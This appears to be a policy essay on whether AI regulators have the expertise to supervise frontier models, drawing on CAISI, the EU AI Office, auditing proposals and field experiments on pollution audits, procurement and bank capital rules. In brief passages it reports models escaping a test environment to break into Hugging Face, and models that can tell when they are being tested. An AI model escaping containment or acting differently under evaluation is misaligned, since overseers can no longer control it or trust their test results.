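A shortage of money is the simplest to fix. IFP estimated in 2026 that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything in the administration's AI plan that is assigned to it, or $26 million for a minimal version. IFP assumed that each technical employee would earn $195,200 and cost about $350,000 in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI bought no computing power. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said at FedScoop's hearing that CAISI needed closer to $100 million.

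A larger budget alone would not get the EU's AI Office the skills it needs, because the EU's pay scales, citizenship rule and slow procedures would still put candidates off. The office also needs to change how it hires. CAISI has less trouble hiring skilled staff than its budget suggests. The publication Transformer described its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, with Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as head of AI safety.

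CAISI also sees unreleased models, but only because developers agree to show them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The AI Office has a right to demand access, but that right may matter less before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the AI Act generally exempts pre-release testing. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the law applied.

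Even good testing may not affect decisions if the testing body lacks legal authority. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, but Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that White House officials told the centre that same month to stop publishing its assessments. In April they had removed its new director after four days. Tripling the staff would not protect the centre from such decisions, though a statute that defined its duties might.

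Proxies help with some of these shortages more than others. An agency can apply a compute threshold with little money, skill or access to models, but it cannot enforce the threshold without the power to give companies orders.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th.) Some of the requests asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. A small office could pursue that many companies at once because a missing summary is easy to spot, but a summary is little help in judging whether a model is dangerous.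 The answers about security are more relevant to that question, but the office needs specialists to assess them.

### Other kinds of regulation also need expertise

A government that distrusts proxies might turn to more familiar tools. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examines four of them, considering whether the technology to comply with each exists and whether an agency could run it. Even disclosure requires an agency to know which information to ask for and how to verify it. Developers may also be unable to provide what the law demands. For example, experts dispute whether watermarks on AI-written text work reliably.

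Like any proxy, the criteria for registration may not track risk, and officials would also face many filings and attempts at evasion. Licensing requires a standard that makes sense across very different uses, followed by years of supervision. Auditing requires agreed measures and independent auditors. In their essay, published soon after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Guha and colleagues judged that no US agency was in a position to audit AI systems.

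That judgement is partly out of date, since CAISI has now run dozens of evaluations. But an evaluation of a model's dangerous skills is narrower than an audit of a company, and CAISI still has no power to require either. The essay's broader argument still holds. Replacing a compute threshold with a licence or a disclosure duty does not remove the need for expertise, and may increase it.

Guha and colleagues also doubt that officials know which harms they are regulating. They recall that fears in 2010 about amateur biologists making pathogens later looked exaggerated, and they question whether language models added much to what a would-be attacker could find online. Their example is dated because it concerns the models of 2023. Still, an agency that cannot estimate how much danger a model adds will have trouble setting either a proxy or a licensing standard.

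### Contractors and outside auditors

An agency can get some of the expertise it lacks from other organisations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks built with the US centre. The AI Office gets technical help from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

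A regulator that buys a test still has to interpret the results. According to IFP, evaluators have to try different tools and instructions to bring out a model's full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, guessed, or failed because the question was faulty. An official who receives only the final score cannot tell a harmless model from one that the contractor tested badly. The official should also know who else the contractor depends on. METR, for instance, has received model access and free usage from several of the companies whose models it studies.

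Auditors could take over more of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent specialists verify developers' safety claims using confidential information, including training records and staff interviews. They would audit the whole company, because a model can cause harm before release and a safe model can be stolen if the company's security is poor.

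Their proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, from AI Assurance Level 1 to Level 4. Level 1 is the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's claims. Only at Level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet. A regulator who accepts an audit today therefore still has to trust the developer to some extent.

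The regulator also has to decide whether to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving to or from the industry. They also want alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. Researchers have tested the effects of that payment arrangement on pollution auditors in India. A separate body would accredit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises financial auditors in the United States. A government would then need fewer experts, because a small team could supervise many auditors, but the team would have to be skilled enough to recognise a bad audit.

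Audits also go out of date, because a company can change a model's software or safeguards within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings be withdrawn when those conditions change. The agency needs someone who can tell a routine update from one that requires a new audit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact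 confidential information and ask for a delay.

These terms are better than those of an evaluator who gets a few days with a finished model. An insider can see how the company uses a model before release and can talk to the people who built it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them. AP points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them altogether. A regulator that relied on these reports could lose its best source when a company had something to hide.

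The agency would also have to read the reports carefully. An agreed scope may leave out the most dangerous use of a model, and a redaction may remove either a trade secret or the detail that matters most. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving regulators the full text in some cases. That would solve the redaction problem only if someone at the agency could understand what the company had wanted to remove.

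### Automated checks

AI systems may eventually do much of the checking. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes laws that take effect only once software can cheaply test whether a company complies. Its example is a ban on exporting the weights of certain models without permission. The ban would cover models that cost more than, say, $10 million to train and make an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen. Testing whether a model does this currently takes human experts, whom a small company may be unable to afford. The ban would therefore not take effect until the Secretary of Commerce found a tool that cost no more than $10,000 per model and had false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each.

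The regulator would have to verify those error rates, which looks very difficult for missed dangers. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an agency would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see it catch every one. Nobody has 300 such models, and if the agency built artificial test cases, it would need experts to judge whether they resembled real ones.

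The paper also suggests rewarding companies that use an approved tool with fewer inspections or a presumption that they have obeyed the law. This would make the tool's result close to a pass mark. The paper would deny the benefit to a company that gave the tool misleading information, so an agency would need a way to catch manipulation that the tool missed. Waiting for the tool is also risky, because dangerous models could arrive before the software that detects them.

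### Building an expert agency

Whichever kind of outside help the government borrows, it still needs some experts of its own. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that Congress should stop working around that need and create a new agency to enforce safety testing and transparency, protect data and promote competition. In their view, current state laws and federal orders depend on a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, which the United States lacks.

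They apply the same argument to a popular alternative, an industry-run regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in summer 2026. But FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI version without a capable agency supervising it would have less authority and less oversight.

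The British institute is the best evidence that a government can build technical capacity. It opened in 2023 and had about 250 staff two years later. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISI. Such capacity costs little by the standards of national security. IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million, which it compares to the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

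Guha and colleagues recommend against a new AI super-agency. They would start by collecting reports of harmful incidents and supervising outside auditors, and they think better regulation of other industries would address some of the risks. Their advice is easiest to follow for familiar harms in sectors that already have a regulator, but no existing agency is the obvious one to supervise a model that can break into computers, advise on chemistry and run its own experiments.

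A more practical objection is that governments recruit more slowly than companies build models. In July 2026, the Commission invited applications for jobs it expects to fill during 2027, so a successful applicant might start more than a year after applying. The American budget process has a similar lag. According to IFP, the administration prepared its fiscal 2027 request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, which changed officials' view of the cyber threat.

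IFP says a good set of tests can run for many years before it needs major changes. That seems optimistic now that models such as Astra can often tell when they are being tested. Experienced staff probably stay useful longer than the tests they write, but in Europe they are hired on one-year contracts, and in the United States the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, talks of recruiting them for "tours of duty".

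Slow recruitment is a good reason to use a proxy until staff are hired, but it doesn't justify delaying the hiring. A small team can also do more if it chooses carefully which developers to examine. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI advised the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). With around 40 people in its safety unit, the office could assign several specialists to each of those developers, but would have almost nobody left to look for dangerous models from other developers.

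## Field experiments on fixed rules, discretion and outside auditors

An agency with few specialists can let its staff choose which companies to examine, or it can follow a fixed procedure that leaves less room for poor judgement and favouritism. Economists have tested such choices in India, Pakistan and Indonesia by working with governments to randomly vary how officials or auditors did their jobs. The experiments dealt with factories, office purchases and poverty relief, so their results apply to AI only where the circumstances are similar.

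### Choosing which plants to inspect

The pollution control board of Gujarat, a state in western India, oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. Its inspectors sample a plant's air and water emissions, and the board can then warn the plant, order it to close or have its electricity cut off. Cases can take months. The board inspected one plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment, but the board ordered it to close again in May and relented only in June, after the plant had changed its production process.

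*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that began in 2009 on 960 of these plants. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for half of the plants and assigned the extra visits by lottery. Inspectors still chose the rest of their visits.

The extra inspections raised the share of pollution readings within the legal limit by just under 4 percentage points, from about 61% at plants under the ordinary system, and the statistical evidence for even this small increase is weak. Officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a report came from, and they responded to similar findings in similar ways, so the board was not simply ignoring the additional reports.

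A better explanation is that the lottery sent inspectors to the wrong plants. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose. Duflo and colleagues built a model of the board's behaviour to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing plants at random. They estimate that half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In their simulations, the inspections the board assigned reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones.

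That comparison makes discretion look better than it would against a sensible rule. A rule that sent inspectors to the largest plants, or to those with the worst past readings, would probably do much better than a lottery, but it might still miss things that inspectors knew. In a supplement to the article, Duflo and colleagues describe pollution readings that they took themselves and never gave to the board. Over the next year, plants where these readings were at least five times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections than plants within the limit, while the average plant received 1.4. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for each plant's size, industry and recent official readings, so the inspectors seem to have had another source of information.

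The regulators still had poor information, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Another simulation in the supplement suggests that the less a regulator can observe, the more it should concentrate its inspections on the few plants with the strongest signs of pollution. A better-informed regulator can spread its inspections more widely because it can trust weaker signs.

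This result supports the advice that the EU's AI Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. However, the simulation adds up ordinary pollution, so overlooking one moderately dirty plant does little harm. A small developer that the Office overlooked could do great harm if its model turned out to be unusually dangerous.

Once they arrived, Gujarat's inspectors also had an easier task than AI officials would, because they could measure chimney emissions and compare them with a legal limit. No instrument measures how dangerous an AI model is. The experiment is therefore better evidence for letting AI officials choose which developers to examine than for letting them decide whether a model is safe.

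### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat also relies on outside auditors. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the board.

The system had strict safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, audit firms could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and firms that filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of collecting and testing the samples. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

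*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of the plants, the researchers chose the auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work, while plants under the old system paid about 24,000. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, known as back-checking. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

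Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. An auditor who wanted to pass a plant without attracting attention would probably report a figure in this range.

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
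| Plant chose and paid its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the table shows that some auditors still made up convenient numbers.

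Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system. The reform therefore did more than attract honest firms. Auditors in both groups measured the same pollutants with the same standard methods, so a more precise measurement rule would not have fixed the underreporting.

Plants with reformed audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that gap, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

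The board's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed a plant's behaviour only if they showed readings high enough to make a costly penalty likely. In the inspection experiment, the board also sent plants a letter reminding them of their legal limits, but this had no measurable effect. Better audits of AI companies might similarly achieve little if they went to a body that cannot penalise anyone, such as the American or British testing centre.

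The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every reformed plant received the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but other things may have changed at the same time. In each year, roughly 30% of the plants in the study filed no audit at all. Over a longer period, auditors might also have started colluding with the people who checked them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The board later issued new guidelines that drew on the findings, according to IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*

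This experiment applies more directly to AI than the other evidence from these countries. An auditor has the same conflict of interest whether its client makes dye or language models, and even the evaluators now working inside AI companies depend on those companies for access. Gujarat's experience also suggests that accrediting and rotating auditors is not enough while companies choose and pay them.

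Copying the reform would be harder with few companies. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a back-check, a team that falsified all 15 reports would have a 96% chance of facing at least one:

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.96

An AI auditor with two clients would have only a 36% chance of having at least one report checked. To match Gujarat's deterrent, the regulator would have to check about 81% of that auditor's reports. The regulator could afford this with so few reports, but only if it can find a second team as skilled as the auditor's.

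Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Duflo and colleagues say auditors may need to be assigned for more than a year when a client's business takes a long time to learn. They expect auditors in a concentrated market to care more about their reputations, but note that concern for reputation has not been enough to keep reporting reliable in the United States without oversight.

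A back-check can also confirm only what a test can measure. A second AI evaluator could rerun a test and discover that the first had misreported the score. But if the test failed to bring out a dangerous skill, both evaluators would reach the same wrong answer.

### Who supervises the official

Governments often try to prevent corruption by making officials get approval before they act. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 procurement officers, who buy supplies for public offices in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. The experiment shifted some authority from the monitors who approve purchases to the officers. It also tested financial rewards for good performance.

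Greater autonomy lowered prices by 9% without reducing the quality of what the officers bought. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. The rewards made little difference overall, but Bandiera and colleagues report that they worked where the monitor approved purchases promptly. Officers with more autonomy spent more time on procurement, but the extra time lowered prices only where the monitor had been causing delays.

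A 2019 draft by Bandiera and colleagues explains that rules can prevent officers from enriching themselves, but someone has to monitor whether officers follow them, and that monitor may be lazy or corrupt too. Whether to give the officer or the monitor more authority depends on which is more committed to the organisation's goals. A government that assesses only its frontline officials may therefore add a layer of control that makes things worse.

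VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study for a general audience, concludes that elaborate approval before purchases probably does more harm than good in many places. It recommends more autonomy and rigorous audits afterwards. This works for office supplies because an auditor can find an inflated price later, and the loss is only money. Relying on later audits would be a poor way to supervise the release of a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

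The officers who gained authority in the experiment were public employees, so the results are more relevant to how an AI agency runs internally and don't support letting AI companies supervise themselves. If an agency's technical staff need approval from a slow senior official for every request to a developer, rewarding the staff for good results may change very little.

### A formula against local knowledge

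In Indonesia, researchers compared judgement with a formula, similar in kind to a compute threshold, for identifying poor families to help. Most potential recipients work informally and have no reliable record of their earnings. Officials can instead count a family's visible assets and use them to estimate how much it consumes, a method called a proxy means test.

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared three methods in an experiment in 640 villages. Some villages used the asset formula, some had residents meet and rank every household from richest to poorest, and the rest combined the two.

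The formula was somewhat better at finding families whose consumption was below $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. The difference was too small to have much effect on poverty in a typical aid programme. The researchers checked whether the community's errors came from powerful villagers steering aid towards themselves, and found that this did not explain them.

Villagers seem to have had a different idea of poverty. An earlier version of the study by Alatas and colleagues reports that the community's choices matched villagers' ratings of themselves and one another more closely than they matched measured spending. Residents were also more satisfied with the community method. The formula was better only if the government defines poverty as low spending. A panel of AI experts and a compute threshold might likewise disagree because the panel is considering a kind of harm that the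 threshold was not meant to track.

A related Indonesian trial let households apply for benefits themselves, which also avoided relying on officials or neighbours. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues found in *Targeting the poor* that this identified poorer recipients than the formula did and cost less to administer. An AI regulator cannot expect the same from voluntary registration, because the developer of a dangerous model, unlike a poor family, may gain by not registering.

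The villagers' good performance may not carry over to AI either, because they had lived for years beside the people they ranked. Nobody knows a new model that well except perhaps its developer, who has a stake in the assessment. The mistakes were also less serious, since a family the method missed lost a benefit, whereas one missed AI model could harm many people.

### After the formula becomes known

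Colombia provides observational evidence of how people adapt to a formula over many years, which a short experiment reveals little about. In the 1990s, the government interviewed families about their housing and other circumstances, converted the answers into a poverty score and used a cutoff to decide who could receive various benefits.

Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found two kinds of abuse. Some local politicians first timed the interviews to suit local elections. Later, around the time local officials received the formula for calculating the score, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores at the cutoff, with far more families scoring just low enough to qualify than just too high. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, so officials seem to have cheated more when they had more to gain from a family's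 vote.

The timing cannot prove that releasing the formula caused the cheating, but an honest process is unlikely to produce such a break exactly where benefits begin. The formula had taken away local officials' power to decide who was poor, but they still controlled the answers that went into it.

AI developers will know a legal threshold from the start, because a government has to publish its laws. If they also calculate their own training compute, they control both the number and the records behind it. Usage records from an outside supplier of computing power would reduce the risk of misreporting, but a developer with its own data centre has no such supplier.

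Cheating would also be harder to spot. In Colombia and Gujarat, researchers had thousands of results and could see that suspiciously many fell on the favourable side of a limit. If only 20 advanced AI models appear in a year, three just below a threshold could easily be a coincidence, so the regulator would have to examine the individual training runs.

### When judgement was worth having

Discretion worked best where officials knew something useful that the formula left out and had little reason to misuse their freedom. Gujarat's inspectors could direct their visits towards dirty plants, and Indonesian villagers identified the poor almost as well as a statistical formula. People misused discretion where an honest answer would lose them money or votes, as with auditors whose clients could replace them and mayors in close elections. Some Gujarat audit firms were more honest at one plant than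 at another because a different party was paying them.

A government can also limit judgement without replacing it. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), an observational study of American bank supervision, examined why examiners disagree about the health of banks. On average, examiners based half of a rating on their subjective view of the bank's management. They also disagreed about how much weight to give more objective matters, such as whether the bank had enough capital. Replacing the examiners with a simple algorithm would have made predictions of bank health worse, but moderate limits on their discretion could make ratings more consistent and more informative.

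Bank supervision is probably closer to AI supervision than the other cases are, since it also involves specialists judging large, complicated companies. An AI agency could likewise fix how much each part of an assessment counts while leaving experts to judge the parts. But it would have trouble choosing the weights. Researchers can compare bank ratings with what later happened to the banks, but there is no similar history of AI disasters.

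This lack of outcomes is the main obstacle to applying any of the experiments. Researchers in Gujarat, Punjab and Indonesia could measure pollution, prices or consumption within a few years and see which method worked. Suppose instead that developers release 20 advanced models a year, and that each has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a catastrophe. Even if nobody checked the models at all, the chance of a year without a catastrophe would be

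0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

and the chance of three such years in a row would be about 30%. An agency that replaced a threshold with expert judgement could therefore see three quiet years and learn almost nothing about whether the change had been wise. To compare the two methods, it would need to count more frequent events, such as near misses or dangerous skills that one evaluator found and another had overlooked.

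## Studies of proxy rules in banking, car emissions and drug approval

Regulators of banks, cars and medicines eventually learn how well their proxies worked, because banks fail, cars burn measurable amounts of fuel, and patients live or die. Researchers in all three fields have compared proxies with outcomes, and some have also observed how companies responded once a proxy affected their profits. Crude measures sometimes did better than sophisticated ones, and even proxies with good scientific support could fail badly.

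### Two ways to measure a bank's safety

A bank's capital is the part of its funding it does not have to repay, mainly its shareholders' money. When borrowers default, the losses reduce capital first, and the bank is insolvent once the capital is gone. Regulators want banks to have a low risk of failure, and as a proxy they require a minimum amount of capital relative to what the bank owns.

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

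risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A leverage ratio counts every asset in full, while a risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets for less. The first Basel Accord, a 1988 international agreement, put assets into four broad groups with weights from 0% to 100%. Mortgages had a weight of 50% and company loans 100%, and banks needed capital equal to at least 8% of the weighted total.

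Two invented banks, each with £100 billion of assets, show how the measures can disagree.

| £ billion | Weight | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 0% | 40 | 10 |
| Mortgages | 50% | 50 | 20 |
| Company loans | 100% | 10 | 70 |
| Risk-weighted assets | | 35 | 80 |
| Capital | | 3.5 | 6 |
| Leverage ratio | | 3.5% | 6% |
| Risk-weighted ratio | | 10% | 7.5% |

Bank A meets the 8% requirement and Bank B does not. If the rule were instead a minimum leverage ratio of 4%, Bank B would pass and Bank A would fail. If a recession destroys 10% of the value of company loans, Bank A loses £1 billion and survives, while Bank B loses £7 billion and fails. If a housing crash destroys 8% of the value of mortgages, Bank A loses £4 billion and fails, while Bank B loses £1.6 billion and survives. Risk weights therefore improve the measure only if the people who set them know which assets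 are dangerous.

### Predicting the failures of 2007–08

*The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a paper by Bank of England officials Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros, found that the leverage ratio and measures based on share prices had predicted the financial crisis better than more complex risk-weighted measures. Haldane and Madouros argued that complicated rules are expensive to apply, depend on models fitted too closely to past data, and encourage people to focus on satisfying the rules themselves.

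Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, repeated the comparison with more measures. Their data cover 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly every bank in the world with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They count 42 of these as failures, including banks that would have collapsed without a government rescue. For each measure, they looked for the cutoff that best separated the failures from the survivors.

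The leverage ratio cutoff that best separated failed banks from survivors was 4.15%. About 74% of the failed banks were below it, compared with about 35% of the survivors, a difference of 39 percentage points. The best cutoff for the risk-weighted ratio gave a difference of only about 22 points. The Swiss bank UBS, which needed large-scale state support, had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, although some of its other indicators looked healthy.

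These results overstate how well both measures identify failing banks, because Aikman and colleagues chose the cutoffs after they knew which banks had failed. The comparison also uses the simple weights of the first Basel Accord, so it cannot show how later, far more elaborate risk models would have performed.

Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio predicted bank failure less well in the United States, where banks already had to meet a leverage requirement before the crisis. They suggest that an indicator's performance may depend on whether regulators enforce it. *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, an opinion article in American Banker from the banking industry's side, reports a stronger result. Among about 8,000 US banks, 400 of which failed between 2007 and 2011, those with higher risk-weighted ratios were less likely to fail, but those with higher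 leverage ratios were more likely to fail.

Most of those 8,000 banks were small, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Enforcement might also explain the difference. If all banks must meet the same minimum, the safest may stay just above it, while banks with riskier loans hold extra capital as a precaution. A high leverage ratio would then sometimes indicate a risky bank. A proxy that worked before a law used it may therefore work less well afterwards.

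### Why a cruder measure can predict better

More information should improve a prediction if the forecaster knows how much weight each piece deserves. Usually the forecaster has to estimate the weights from past cases, and with few cases the estimates are unreliable. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains because a method leaves something out. Variance is how much its predictions would change if the forecaster had collected different data. Noise is the error that no method can remove.

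Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, while a complex model has a bias of 1 and a variance of 16. Leaving out noise, the error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 10 for the simple rule and 17 for the complex model. With ten times as much data, both variances might fall to a tenth, which would reduce the simple rule's error to 9.1 and the complex model's to 2.6.

Aikman and colleagues use London's daily temperatures to illustrate how simple models can predict better than complex ones when data are limited. When researchers fitted curves to 30 noisy readings, a fairly simple curve predicted the whole year best, and one that was too simple still predicted better than one with many more bends. In investment, dividing money equally among 25 assets can do better than calculating the ideal portfolio unless the investor has more than 3,000 months of data.

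Aikman and colleagues simulated defaults on company loans, using records from 1920 to 2011, to compare two ways of setting bank capital. One uses fixed risk weights. In the other, from the second Basel Accord, a bank estimates the probability that each group of borrowers will default, and a formula converts the estimates into required capital. The formula's designers meant losses to exceed capital only once in 1,000 years. In the simulation, with estimates based on the previous five years, losses exceeded capital about ten times as often.

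The estimates failed because defaults come in clusters. After several calm years, the bad years dropped out of the calculation, so estimated risk and required capital fell just before the next wave of defaults. The fixed weights produced no shortfalls for a typical portfolio of loans. They also required about 50% more capital than the estimates, but they still did better when Aikman and colleagues rescaled them to require the same amount on average.

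The complex method did work better for the riskiest loans, which default often enough to provide plenty of data, though it required two to three times as much capital for them. It also reached its intended failure rate for the typical portfolio when it used about 20 years of records. Setting a minimum for estimated risk removed most of its shortfalls, so a simple rule can protect against the worst errors of a complex one.

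This argument favours simple measures for AI regulators, who have a few dozen advanced models and no catastrophes to learn from, and good reason to fear rare disasters more than frequent small losses. However, more evidence does not reduce a simple rule's bias. A compute threshold that misses small models trained on biological data will keep missing them until someone adds another test.

A rule can use several measures and still be simple. Aikman and colleagues built a short decision tree for banks, like those doctors use to decide which patients with chest pain need intensive care. A bank with a leverage ratio below 4.1% gets a red flag, whatever its other figures. A bank above that level also gets one if its stock-market value is low relative to its risk-weighted assets. The remaining banks get a green flag if they borrow little from financial markets or if their loans are not too large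 compared with their deposits.

The decision tree flagged 82% of the banks that failed, but also half of those that survived. On banks not used to set the cutoffs, such trees did about as well as a standard statistical model. An official can apply one with four numbers and explain the result in a sentence. A false alarm rate of one half may be acceptable for choosing which banks to examine, but would be too high for deciding which to close.

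Even then, the tree missed Wachovia, a large American bank with a leverage ratio of 5.6% and unusually heavy exposure to risky mortgages. Someone who looked at its loans might have noticed the problem. Haldane also wanted more experienced supervisors to apply the shorter rulebook, so his argument gives little support to a government that adopts simple rules to avoid hiring experts.

### When banks estimate their own risk

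The simulations assumed honest estimates. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examined what German banks did after 2007, when the second Basel Accord let them use their own risk models to calculate required capital. Many banks had over 100 models with thousands of parameters. Supervisors had to approve each model and often waited for more data before doing so.

Because approval came gradually, a bank could have some loans under the new system and others still under the old one. A company might also borrow from two banks when only one had moved its loan to the new system. Both banks estimated the company's probability of defaulting within a year, but the estimate affected required capital only at the bank that had moved its loan.

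Behn and colleagues found that estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when they determined how much capital a bank had to hold. If a bank put the chance at 1% when its estimate didn't affect its capital, a bank whose estimate did affect its capital would report roughly 0.7 to 0.8%. The gap was widest where banks gained most from understating risk, including at banks that were short of capital. If the capital formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

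Banks seem to have known about the risk, since they charged at least as much interest on the loans with lower reported probabilities. Yet a supervisor looking for altered numbers would have found little, because the estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new system. The underestimates were larger for loans that banks made after the reform.

Only the largest banks could afford the new system, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept fixed weights. The rule was designed to measure risk more accurately, but it lowered capital most at the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Behn and colleagues do not claim that the reform made society worse off overall, because the extra lending may have had benefits they did not measure.

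An AI law would resemble this system if the safeguards it required depended on the developer's own estimate of a model's risk. Regulators would have to approve a method that the developer understands much better than they do, and the developer would save money whenever the estimate came out low. German bank supervisors were far better staffed than any AI regulator, but their approval did not prevent the problem.

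### What a leverage ratio rewards

The usual objection to the leverage ratio is that it gives banks a reason to hold riskier assets. With a required ratio of 4%, a bank needs £4 million of capital to lend £100 million, however risky the borrower. A safe loan that earns £1 million a year after the bank's other costs returns 25% on that capital, while a risky one that earns £2 million returns 50%, as long as the borrower keeps paying.

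American banks seem to have responded in this way. Liberty Street Economics (2020), a research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared fifteen large banks covered by a new leverage rule with the eighteen next largest, which otherwise faced similar regulation. The covered banks moved into riskier securities in 2014, when regulators settled the details of the rule, years before the 2018 compliance deadline. The researchers found no further shift after the deadline.

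By contrast, *The leverage ratio* (Smith, 2020), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, concludes that the requirement does not appear to have caused excessive risk-taking. Both findings could be right, because a bank can hold riskier assets and still be less likely to fail. A bank with capital equal to 3% of its assets fails if those assets lose 4% of their value. If a leverage rule makes it raise its capital to 5%, it can switch to assets that might lose 4.5% and still survive that loss.

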